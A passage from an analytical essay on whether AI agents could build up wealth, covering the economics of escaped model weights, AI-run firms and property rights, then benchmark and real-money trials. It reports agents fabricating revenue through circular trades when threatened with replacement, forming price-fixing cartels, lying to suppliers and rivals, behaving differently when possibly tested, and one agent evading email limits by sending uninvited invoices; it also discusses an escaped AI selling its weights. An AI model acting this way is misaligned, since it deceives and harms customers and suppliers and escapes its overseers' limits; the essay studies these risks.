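But the employee may also know the fund's secret trading strategies, which are perhaps worth closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%, and can sell them to another fund. Alice is in a similar position. An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, so an escaped copy has what Alpha spent $1 trillion to make.

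A rival company, Beta, wants to sell the same services as Alpha. If a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times the training cost, or $1–3 trillion, and competition halves the available profit, Alpha and Beta would share $0.5–1.5 trillion. If Beta wins between 10% and 50% of the market, it should be willing to pay Alice between $50 billion and $750 billion. Xu and Shulman give the top of the range as $1.5 trillion, apparently because they did not halve the profit at that end, but $750 billion would still be an enormous fortune.

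They expect the market for such systems to make up a moderate share of the world's wealth, based on an argument by Christiano about investors. If it is worth spending some sum on an AI system that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth spending half as much six months earlier on one that would only transform the economy, and collecting six months of huge profits. Investors who expect this will invest early and bid up the price of computers and researchers. The system that eventually escapes will therefore be a very expensive asset.

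Another commenter, Ben Pace, objected that a second seller can cut profits by much more than half, since two rivals can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu replied that he was unsure how this works in practice and had found no data in a brief search. If competition eliminated 90% of the profit instead of half, the same calculation would value Alice at between $10 billion and $150 billion, which is much less but still far more than anyone is likely to earn from planners.

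Getting paid would be a bigger problem. Beta will want to test the weights before handing over billions of dollars, and once it has them it can run them without paying. A court is unlikely to enforce a debt owed to an escaped program. Alice could keep the weights and rent out its work instead, but then it would need a lot of hardware and would end up competing with Alpha after all.

Other commenters thought comparing resources was a mistake. Donald Hobson argued that a clever system could steal money or sabotage a company, so Alpha's larger budget might not protect it. Daniel Kokotajlo compared Alice to the few conquistadors who overcame far larger societies, and suggested that the copy still inside Alpha might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine its owner. He conceded that Alpha might be better able to call on the government for military strikes.

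They may be right about Alice, but theft, sabotage and conquest are part of the sudden-takeover scenario, which doesn't require a profitable business. The intellectual-property argument also has little relevance to an ordinary agent built on an open model, whose weights have no resale value. The planner shop could sell its customer list and some sales records, which might be worth a few thousand dollars. The argument matters for the ownerless version mainly if an advanced model escapes while its weights are still secret.

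### Firms that copy their best workers

Even without an escape, some firms might keep an advantage that competition could not remove. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asks what a company would be like if AI systems as capable as people did all its work and management. He puts his confidence in the general picture at 25%.

Good workers are scarce and slow to train. An AI-run firm could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that works well together. It would pay for training once and spread the cost over every copy. If it costs $100,000 to learn which advertisements sell planners, a firm with 10,000 agents spends $10 per agent, while a lone agent has to pay the full $100,000. Copies could also send what they learn back to a central AI manager, which would see far more of the business than any human chief executive can.

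Patel borrows a puzzle from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't reproduce themselves until they have taken over every market. Gwern's answer is that companies consist of people, who are hard to copy, so a successful firm can't reliably create a second one with the same habits and skills. A firm made of software could do this, so the best ones would multiply, and competition would select among whole firms much faster than it does now.

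AI could produce very large companies. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist to avoid the cost of arranging every piece of work through the market, and Patel expects AI to lower the cost of organising work inside a firm. But he doubts that one company would absorb the whole economy. Internal planning needs an outside check, which profit and loss now provide, and a firm that grows too large may lose touch with what its customers want. Computing also costs money. A firm that splits a fixed budget between two agents may finish sooner, but each agent has half as much computing to use, and the two must spend some of it keeping each other informed.

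The ability to copy workers does not by itself make a firm richer than its rivals. If every planner shop rents the same model, each can have a million copies of the same worker, and the extra output lowers prices. Patel recognises this and expects intellectual property to become the essence of a firm, because a rival can create equally skilled workers but still lacks the firm's private data. His example is the driving data behind Tesla's self-driving software, which General Motors could not obtain by hiring Tesla's engineers.

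For online businesses, the equivalent would be years of records on what people click and buy. A marketplace has these records for every shop that sells through it, while each shop has only its own. If Patel is right about where lasting advantages come from, large platforms are better placed to accumulate wealth than the agents trading on them.

He also expects shareholders to have more trouble supervising their companies, because AI managers would know almost everything about the business while outside shareholders would know as little as they do today. A firm could therefore build up wealth while its legal owners understood less and less of how it did so.

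### Whether saving everything wins

Even if some firms became rich and reinvested everything, Christiano claims, they would gain only very slowly on firms that spend part of their income on people. He bases this on a numerical example in which the average savings rate is 99% and his own is 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, his share of it has fallen by about half.

He gave no formula. The simplest model assumes that everyone earns the same return and that wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, the 95% saver's wealth then grows by a factor of

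$$10{,}000^{0.95/0.99} \approx 6{,}890$$

so the saver's share of the economy falls by about 31%. Christiano's estimate of a half was therefore too pessimistic on this model, and his conclusion holds with room to spare.

The result is much worse if the percentages refer to total wealth. Suppose an owner spends 5% of their fortune every year while everyone else spends 1% of theirs. If the economy grows by 10% a year, it takes about 97 years to grow 10,000-fold, and the owner's share falls by about 98% in that time. Christiano's figure of a half fits this second model only if the economy grows by roughly 73% a year. A savings rate normally means a share of income, so the first model is the more natural reading. The 98% figure also overstates the weakness of his reasoning, because basic needs don't grow with wealth. A household that needs $50,000 a year spends 5% of a $1 million fortune but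 only 0.5% of a $10 million one.

However, a savings rate of 95% is very high. Christiano put the world's current rate at about 25% and noted that power-seeking organisations might save nearly everything. If the economy grows 10,000-fold at the pace of those who save all their income, someone who saves 25% becomes ten times richer, but their share of total wealth falls by 99.9%. This outcome, in which people grow much richer but lose nearly all their influence, is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Christiano thought taxes would counteract the effect, since they typically move far more from high savers to low savers than the gap in his example.

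People might also decide to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI* models households that expect future AI labour to go to whoever owns the most wealth. Each household saves heavily to secure a larger share, and interest rates could rise to 10–16%. Because every household does this, none gains on the others. People in this model largely keep up in accumulating wealth, but their living standards fall in the meantime because they have less to spend.

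A 2012 post on Carl Shulman's blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, makes a similar argument about the settlement of space. It compares "Eudaimonians", who want to create worthwhile lives, with "Locusts", who want only to expand as fast as possible. It argues that the two would be almost equally competitive, because Eudaimonians can also expand at close to the maximum speed. For an owner on Earth, the strategy of reinvesting first works only if the owner still cares about people afterward.

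Differences in returns matter more than small differences in saving. If AI-run firms earn 12% a year and human investors earn 8%, and both reinvest everything, the firms' wealth grows 10,000-fold in about 81 years. The investors' wealth grows about 520-fold, so it falls by about 95% relative to the firms'. The investors can't close that gap by saving more because they already save everything. They need to own shares in the firms that earn 12%. Davidson's point that people can have AI systems invest for them is therefore important, although it only helps people who have something to invest.

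### Who buys when wages fall

Agents that replace workers also remove customers. A reader of Patel's essay gave the example of Google, which depends on other companies' advertising and may therefore eventually lose revenue if it replaces its engineers with AI.

When a copywriter loses a job, the money that paid their wages goes to the employer as profit, to a computing company, or to customers through lower prices. Whoever receives it can spend it, but they may not spend it on planners. If parents who lose their wages cut their spending on household goods by half, the $1 million market falls to $500,000 and supports 12,500 agents instead of 25,000. Selling cheap consumer goods is a particularly bad business when most income goes to a few wealthy owners.

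Companies can also sell to each other, as they do in Critch's Production Web, so total demand can remain high even if households buy little. This would favour agents that sell software or sales leads to businesses over agents that sell to the public.

Whether wages would fall so far is disputed. In the discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, one side pointed to what economists call cost disease. As factories became more productive in the twentieth century, manufactured goods became cheaper and manufacturing's share of the economy shrank, while the share of work that machines could not do grew. If AI does most tasks but not all, the remaining human work could become more valuable in the same way.

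A critic replied that in the long term, perhaps 10 to 30 years, AI will be able to do every task, and people will have a comparative advantage in nothing. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in the work for which it gives up the least. Strictly speaking, people would always have a comparative advantage in something, but the critic's real point is that the work might not pay enough to live on.

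Free entry keeps agents poor, but it also pushes down the pay of people who do the same work. Suppose a copywriter needs $60 a day for food and rent, and an agent does the same day's work for $40. If agents are scarce, their owners will use them for more valuable jobs, and somebody may still hire the copywriter. If anyone can start another agent for $40, nobody has a reason to pay the copywriter more than that. The copywriter can still find work, but the pay no longer covers food and rent.

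### Whether property rights keep people rich

The usual reply is that people don't need wages if they own property and the law continues to protect it. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer Daniel Filan describes an economy in which AI systems do basically all the work. People own land and companies, live on the proceeds, and buy things from highly productive AI systems. Assadi agrees that this is what he has in mind.

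Filan asks what people would own if AI systems had property rights, since people presumably wouldn't own the AI systems. Those systems might be the most valuable assets in such an economy. A person with $1 million in shares that pay 5% a year receives $50,000 without working, while a tenant with no savings gets no income from property, however carefully the courts protect it.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law must give advanced AI systems basic private-law rights, such as those covering property and contracts, before it can usefully impose duties on them. With those rights, an ownerless agent could legally keep its profits and sue a customer who didn't pay, and Alice could enforce a sale to Beta. These rights might make such systems easier to regulate, but they would also remove some of the obstacles to their building up wealth.

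People who already own a great deal can't take their position for granted either. *Dos Capital* discusses the claim that the economist Thomas Piketty, in his account of growing inequality, may have unintentionally described a future with AI. It lists the assumptions behind that forecast, several of which usually go unstated. People must remain the main holders of capital and invest it sensibly, even when AI systems are much cleverer than they are. Governments must never redistribute much wealth, and everyone must respect property claims indefinitely, at any scale. The last two assumptions are in tension, because a majority with no wages and no property would have strong reasons to vote for redistribution.

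Secure ownership doesn't guarantee that people can afford what they need. In a discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a critic expected space to become more valuable for robots and computers than for people. Suppose a pensioner receives $50,000 a year from shares and pays $15,000 in rent. If companies that want the land for data centres legally push the rent up to $60,000, the landlord becomes much richer, while the pensioner still owns every share but can no longer afford the home.

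## Simulated businesses and experiments on behaviour under a profit goal

The economic arguments mostly assume that an agent can already run a profitable business. Researchers have tested that assumption in simulated markets, which also give some idea of how agents treat suppliers, rivals and customers when profit is their only goal.

### One vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a simulated vending business built by the founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent starts with $500 and a twelve-slot machine that costs $2 a day to run. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders by email, sets prices, and has a second agent fill the machine and collect the cash. Another AI model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines how much customers buy based on price, weather, day of the week and variety. The score is the agent's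 cash plus its unsold stock at cost, regardless of how the agent obtained them.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the AI company Anthropic, averaged $2,218 over five runs. One person who hadn't seen the task before tried it for five hours and finished with $844. One beginner's result is very little evidence of how well people run vending machines. The model's five runs give some idea of its reliability. The worst ended with $476, less than it started with, and at least one run sold nothing.

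Every model had runs that collapsed. In one Sonnet run, the agent believed a delivery had arrived before it had, couldn't fill the machine, and wrongly concluded that the business had failed. It announced it was closing down, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when the agent's working memory filled up, so they doubt that forgetting was the cause. The models rarely recovered after going wrong.

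This is a serious problem for a business that has to keep going, since even a small daily risk adds up. If an agent has a 1% chance each day of getting into a state it can't get out of, the chance that it is still trading after a year is

$$0.99^{365} \approx 0.026$$

or less than 3%.

That test used models that are now very old. Its successor covers a full simulated year and scores agents only on their bank balance at the end. On the September 2026 leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182. The new version is also harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who want refunds.

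Agents can now stay on course for a simulated year, which was in doubt in early 2025, but they still miss most of the money they could make. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. Most human beginners would presumably make much less than that.

### Twenty machines and a simple rule

Agents can be compared with human experts, but also with ordinary software, which an owner could run for almost nothing. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with such software. Each agent manages 20 vending machines in factories, offices, housing blocks and similar places for 180 simulated days. It starts with 40,000 yuan, chooses from 1,372 products and stocks all the machines from one warehouse. Orders take three days to arrive, and every visit to a machine costs 35 yuan.

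The competing software follows fixed rules. It sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales, restocks each site weekly, and tests whether price changes raise profit. Shi and colleagues ran each of five AI models three times and rewarded them for cash plus unexpired stock.

| Operator | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Gain per dollar of inference (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 1,117 |
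| Fixed rules | 211 | No inference cost |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 1,920 |

All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol outperformed the rules, in all three of its runs. The other agents often made mistakes that a shopkeeper would notice. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when the warehouse already held 2,158. DeepSeek's agent paid for a visit to one machine to add four items. The agents didn't clearly learn from experience either. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on.

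When inference cost is counted, GPT-6.1 Sol drops from first place to last, DeepSeek rises from third to first, and GLM-5.3-Flash stays second. GPT-6.1 Sol's figures imply that it used about $240 of computing per run, while DeepSeek used about $3. GPT-6.1 Sol is still the better choice for an owner with one network of machines, because it brings in about 175,000 yuan (roughly $25,000) more. DeepSeek would be better for someone who could start a new network for every $3 spent, but running 80 networks for the same $240 would require 80 times as many customers, and the simulation supplies customers for only one network.

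Shi and colleagues built their simulated customers from the sales records of 99 real machines, and the model reproduced total sales in a later test period to within 0.7%. However, they themselves chose the profit margins and the customers' response to price, so the profits are not a reliable forecast. Higher margins would make every agent look more profitable. The comparison with the fixed rules is more informative, since the rules faced the same customers.

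The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance work, which needs different skills from keeping a machine full. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that human freelancers had already completed, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. At launch, the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. The models in the table above are all newer than that score, which shouldn't be taken as a guide to what they can do.

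A low success rate hurts a freelancer more than a shop. An agent that attempts $200 projects and succeeds at one in forty takes in an average of $5 per attempt, and the other thirty-nine clients have a reason to leave a bad review. An owner could avoid this by having the agent take only jobs it is likely to finish, if the agent can tell which those are.

### Six coffee firms and a sales target

In AutoVend, wholesale prices are fixed and suppliers cannot bargain. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small supply chain in which all the firms can bargain. Two farmers sell beans to two roasters, who sell coffee to two retailers, and an AI agent runs each firm. The model under test runs one roaster for 90 simulated days, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The agents' goal is net income, and each model had three runs.

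Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with an average of $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $5,577. Three of the eight models did worse than a roaster that followed fixed rules. Sonnet had come fourth of five in AutoVend, so doing well in one simulated business is a poor guide to doing well in another. Sonnet may have earned more partly because it is good at haggling. It offered farmers 15% less than they asked and paid about $4 a kilogram, while other models paid $5–7. Sugiura and colleagues point out that this money came largely from the farmers and did not add to the value of the market. Hard bargaining is legal, and it is a very common way for profit to conflict with other people's interests.

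None of the tested agents did anything dishonest in these runs, and none messaged the rival roaster. Sugiura and colleagues then told both roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, which was more than any model had managed without a target. The researchers also told them that profit was irrelevant and that "how you achieve the revenue target is fully your decision".

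GPT-6 Astra responded by proposing what auditors call a circular trade. Each roaster sells the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Both firms record $30,000 of revenue, although neither has earned anything. In a second experiment, the target was $8,000 of profit, and the roasters could sell each other a single kilogram of beans for $12,000. The seller books nearly the whole price as profit, while the buyer records the kilogram as stock worth $12,000. A third experiment kept the profit target but revalued leftover stock at market prices at the end of the month.

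The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which an inflated circular trade took place when GPT-6 Astra ran the first roaster.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target with stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trades helped the agents hit their targets but damaged the real business. In one run, a roaster turned away orders from both retailers because roasting would have used up its vastly overpriced kilogram of coffee. Revaluing the stock stopped most of the trades, but two GPT-6 Astra agents then found a way to influence the market price used in the revaluation. Near the end of the month, they stopped selling their specialty coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the rules allowed.

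The instructions did not forbid any of this, and telling an agent that the method is up to it comes close to inviting it. When Sugiura and colleagues added one sentence, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, the inflated trades disappeared, and the agents pursued the target by selling below cost instead. This sort of misconduct therefore looks easy to prevent, but an owner who would rather not know how the agent meets its targets can leave the sentence out.

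Claude Sonnet 5.5's refusals are encouraging, but they would protect a large market less well than this small one. GPT-6 Astra had only one rival to ask. Suppose that three out of four firms would refuse such a trade and that a dishonest agent can approach ten of them. The chance that at least one accepts is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$$

so one honest partner is a good safeguard only when there is nobody else to approach.

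### Broken truces

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location, compete for the same customers and can write to each other. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety testing, the instructions in one such test included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents.

In an early case of price-fixing, described by Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this months later in simulated time. The conduct of newer models has not steadily improved. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer cartels and no sign of the deceptive and power-seeking conduct of earlier models, along with lower earnings. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that much of this conduct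 had returned. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

In separate simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. With only 12 runs per model, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. It is safer to conclude that both models form cartels fairly often than that Fable 5 does so twice as often as Opus 4.8.

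Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a July contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, in which all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Some invented sales figures show what Sol stood to gain. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three sellers keep to the agreed $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a profit of $65 a day. If one seller charges $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15, it sells all 300 and makes $192, which is $127 more. If the others find out the next day and cut their prices to cost, nobody makes a profit, and two days of this price war cancel the cheat's gain. If they take a week to notice, the cheat is $889 ahead, and the price war has to last about two weeks to cancel that.

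An agent can profit by hiding a broken promise. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 dropped a pricing agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both competitors undercut it. Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler without being asked, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and it refunded customers a total of only $8.54 across six Arena runs. It recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against the practice, but later moved towards similar schemes anyway.

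It is much less clear whether this behaviour increased profits. According to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke the most promises and came second. But the three models have different skills, so the ranking doesn't show what Opus 5 would have earned if it had kept its word. The lower earnings of the better-behaved Opus 4.8 are hard to interpret for the same reason. A proper test would run one model many times under the same conditions and forbid lying in half of the runs.

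The balances are more useful as evidence about competition. In Vending-Bench 2, where each model runs a vending machine without rivals, Sol makes about $9,600 and Opus 5 about $11,200. Both make considerably less in the Arena, even with all the attempts at collusion. Two competitors were enough to lower profits, roughly as the argument about free entry predicts.

### Training a model to win customers

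The developers of all these agents had trained them for many purposes besides making money, including honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou tested the effect of training models to win customers. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote competing sales pitches based on descriptions of real products. Another AI model played customers with a range of invented personalities and chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained the sellers on the winning pitches and, in a second method, also on the customers' comments.

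This training can produce deception even if nobody intends it. If the planner shop's agent writes one pitch that describes the allergy chart accurately and another that says doctors approve of it, and customers prefer the second, the training makes the agent more likely to make similar claims. The customers can't check the claim, and the training rewards persuasive claims whether or not they are true.

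El and Zou then used another model to compare the pitches with the product descriptions. Although the sellers had instructions to stay truthful throughout, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing. El and Zou repeated the experiment with election campaigns, where a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and with social media posts, where 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

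These are relative increases, so the absolute increases may be small. If 50 of every 1,000 pitches were misleading before training, a 14% increase would bring the number to 57. The experiment also doesn't show that the false pitches sold best. Sales and deception rose together, but training may have made the pitches more vivid, which could have increased both. Testing whether deception itself raises sales would require comparing truthful and untruthful pitches of similar quality for the same product.

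In CoffeeBench, a ban on fraud stopped the inflated trades, but in *Moloch's Bargain*, deception increased despite an instruction to be truthful. The two experiments used very different models, but a plausible explanation is that a written rule works well once a model's training is finished and less well while training keeps rewarding the model for breaking it. Training an agent on a shop's daily takings might reward it in this way.

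### Raising prices without an agreement

The agents in the Arena wrote to each other about prices, which left a record. Collusion is harder to stop when sellers never communicate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this case in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024. Two agents based on GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 rounds. In each round, they saw earlier prices and their own results, set a price, and could leave notes for themselves. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

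The agents soon set prices and earned profits above competitive levels. Fish and colleagues gave them two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each, and found that harmless-looking differences in wording greatly affected how high prices went. They also found that the agents held back from undercutting each other partly to avoid a price war. As in the vending example, a seller that expects to lose more from a price war than it would gain from a day of undercutting has a reason to keep its price high, whether or not its rival sends it a message.

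The misconduct was clearly profitable in this experiment, unlike in the Arena contest. It may not count as misconduct, because many legal systems treat an agreement to fix prices very differently from two sellers separately deciding to charge a lot, although customers pay more in either case.

Later experiments examined what makes collusion easier or harder. Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, studied a market in which AI buyers and sellers make offers continuously. Sellers colluded more when they could write to each other, and some models colluded more than others. Signs of oversight or pressure from a boss also changed the sellers' behaviour.

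The most important question for online shops is whether high prices survive when sellers differ. In Fish's basic experiment, both agents ran on the same model and had the same information. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo and colleagues, 2026) found that similar agents held prices about 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when some agents gave less weight to future profits than others, and to 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding more competitors also broke up the collusion. Mixing larger and smaller models did not break it up, because the smaller ones tended to follow the larger.

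AI agents are thus unlikely to keep prices high in a marketplace with forty sellers of allergy charts, at least without messaging each other. Collusion is more likely among two or three large firms that use similar models and data. It is therefore more relevant to the owned version of the claim, where a few businesses grow rich, than to the volume version. It could also let those few businesses keep profits that competition would otherwise remove.

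### Whether the agents were only playing a game

If an AI model treats a simulation as a game, we may learn little from its lies to an imaginary supplier about how it would treat a real one. People who bluff at poker, for example, aren't usually dishonest at work. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that *Vending-Bench Arena* agents knew they were in a simulation and competing against other models, which is some evidence that they saw it as a game.

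Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 were also more favourable. TechFeed notes that only days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic had reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since a model may behave honestly in a conversation designed to test its honesty but ruthlessly in a contest that rewards only money. Models may also behave unusually well when they suspect that someone is checking, in which case Anthropic's result would be misleading.

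Petersson answers the objection by saying that people can reliably tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can. This seems right, if incomplete. An agent sees emails, stock levels and a bank balance whether the shop is real or simulated. If it is ruthless whenever it thinks it is in a game, mistaking a real shop for a simulated one just once is enough for it to send a real supplier the false quote.

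But Petersson's answer shows only that the risk exists. The single sentence in CoffeeBench fits the objection quite well, since a player who learns that a move is against the rules stops making it. An agent in a real business might assume from the start that fraud is against the rules. The Sherman Act episode is evidence against the objection, because Opus 5 had itself identified the rule and carried on. The only way to settle this is to watch how the same models behave with real customers and money.

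### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation is easier than running a real business, even for an agent that treats it as completely real. A real wholesaler can ask to see the competing quote. In the original Vending-Bench, customers respond to price, variety and the weather but don't remember how the seller treated them last month. El and Zou's simulated customers choose a product but never use it. Simulated marketplaces don't close an agent's account and keep its money, and simulated customers don't sue.

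All of these omissions make dishonesty look more profitable than it is. They matter most for sellers who depend on repeat customers and least for those who sell mainly to one-time customers. The divergence condition requires both that agents will lie under a profit goal and that lying will remain profitable. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the first requirement than for the second.

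Suppose an honest planner shop makes $10 a day, and a false claim about doctors would raise this to $14. The marketplace is slow to notice such claims, and has a 1% chance of closing the dishonest shop on any given day. That shop then lasts 100 days on average and makes $1,400. The honest shop passes that total after 140 days, so on these figures an owner who plans to stay in business makes more money by being honest.

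However, if the owner can reopen under a new name for $50, the dishonest shop makes $1,350 every 100 days, or $13.50 a day, and stays ahead indefinitely. Honesty would be more profitable only if reopening cost more than $400. Reopening costs little for a business that consists of software, a listing and a payment account, and none of these simulations includes this cost.

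## Trials in which AI agents ran businesses with real money

Bottleneck Labs, a small research company, has run two online trials with real bank accounts and real potential customers. It benefits from attention, and it puts its most alarming numbers in its headlines. But it published full logs of the agents' actions in the larger trial, so other people can check its claims.

### Seven agents with 72 hours

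Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the larger trial. Seven agents, each built on a different leading model, received $300, an unrestricted computer, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe. Bottleneck Labs told them to "make as much money as you can" and gave them 72 hours.

Almost all of the agents chose to sleep for most of the trial. Together they sent 2,797 emails and billed strangers $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. No customer paid any of them, and their only income was $5 that one agent paid itself. Their combined funds fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20.

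Inference cost about $2,800 on top of that, so to break even on computing alone, the average agent would have had to bring in

$$\frac{\$2{,}800}{7 \text{ agents} \times 3 \text{ days}} \approx \$133 \text{ a day}$$

etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) gives the exact bill as $2,833.35, which raises the daily cost to $135. The cost per day of running was slightly higher than that, because Bottleneck Labs stopped two of the agents early. A shop selling $6 planners would need to sell more than 22 a day to cover $133, before paying for advertising.

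The agents used about $1 of inference for each email they sent. If every sale had been worth $49, they would have needed about one sale per 48 emails to cover that cost.

Bottleneck Labs paid for the inference separately. If the agents had paid for it, the average one would have used up its $300 in about two and a quarter days, before the trial ended. Cheaper models would have lasted longer. DeepSeek's agent in the AutoVend simulation, for example, needed only about $3 of computing per run. But the businesses would have lost money even with free computing, because they had no revenue and spent $360 on advertising, subscriptions and the like.

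### From a free report to an invoice

One agent, which Bottleneck Labs called Quinn, ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. It started with a reasonable idea, a service called CodeProbe that checks the quality of publicly available software. Quinn wrote free reports on several projects and emailed them to the owners to try to sell them a more thorough audit. One developer recommended CodeProbe on social media in return for a free report.

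Quinn then reached its email provider's sending limit. It bought a subscription to a second provider, Mailjet, and sent another 113 messages before Mailjet temporarily blocked the account. Stripe emails the customer whenever a business issues an invoice, and these emails didn't count towards Quinn's limit. So Quinn issued 50 invoices to people who had ordered nothing, for amounts between $49 and $599, totalling $12,350.

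In its recorded reasoning, Quinn considered whether sending an uninvited invoice was too aggressive. It concluded that billing the recipients for the paid audit was "a legitimate sales action" because they had already had a free one. It also described Stripe as a legitimate way around the delivery problem. Free samples are normal marketing, and plenty of firms change email providers, but by the end the agent was using a demand for payment as an advertisement, and a busy recipient might have paid it.

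Bottleneck Labs stopped Quinn and cancelled all the invoices when complaints arrived, so we don't know whether the method would have made money. But it wouldn't have needed to work often. The average invoice was for $247, so if two out of fifty recipients (4%) had paid by mistake and not asked for their money back, Quinn would have brought in $494. The average agent's inference cost about $400 for three days. By comparison, nobody bought the paid audit.

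An agent running on Grok 4.5 did much the same thing. It offered to rewrite CVs and took 373 email addresses from an online thread where people were looking for work. One of those people complained publicly about receiving roughly three messages a day. When the agent reached its email limit, it too switched to Stripe, and it billed strangers for $81 before Bottleneck Labs stopped it.

After spam filters blocked its emails, another agent, built on Muse 1.2, ordered 6,000 fake page views through a free trial of an automated traffic service, according to etailment. The fake visits could not produce sales, and they misled only the agent itself.

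### An app with a deadline

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a July trial in which a single agent took over an existing business for 24 hours. The business was GutCheck, an iPhone toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome, which had 61 users. The agent had $350 and unlimited inference.

The agent made some useful changes to the code and then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to promote the app. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. The founder of a patient support group gave it permission to promote GutCheck on the group's forum, and when a check for automated visitors blocked the agent, he posted the message for it.

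As the deadline approached, the agent paid a testing service $99.50 for 50 people to try the app and encouraged them to pay for it. It also sent many emails to people who had been testing GutCheck, and changed the price six times in the final 12 hours, ending at zero. The app finished with 66 users and no new revenue. Even if all five additional users were paid testers, each cost about $20.

*GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) reports that the full version of the agent's instructions threatened to close the company permanently unless revenue and user numbers rose significantly, and said that unspent money would count for nothing. These instructions encouraged the agent to buy fake growth, since an agent that takes them literally has little reason not to.

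GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the 72-hour trial and seems to have behaved much more mildly. It offered to improve companies' web pages, sent 20 messages without getting a reply, and spent $58 on advertising. The closest it came to a sale was a $19 order that the customer never paid for. One run with each set of instructions can't prove that the threat caused the difference, but the result fits the CoffeeBench simulation, where agents began to fake their sales only after the researchers threatened to replace them.

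The trials also weaken the argument that agents misbehave in simulations because they think they are playing a game. Quinn invoiced real people through a real payment company. An agent with an empty inbox and a three-day deadline might still suspect a test, but an agent running an ordinary new business might suspect one too.

### An office shop that learned to charge enough

Both of Bottleneck Labs' trials failed largely because the agents couldn't reach willing customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), run with Andon Labs, didn't have this problem because its shop was inside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters.

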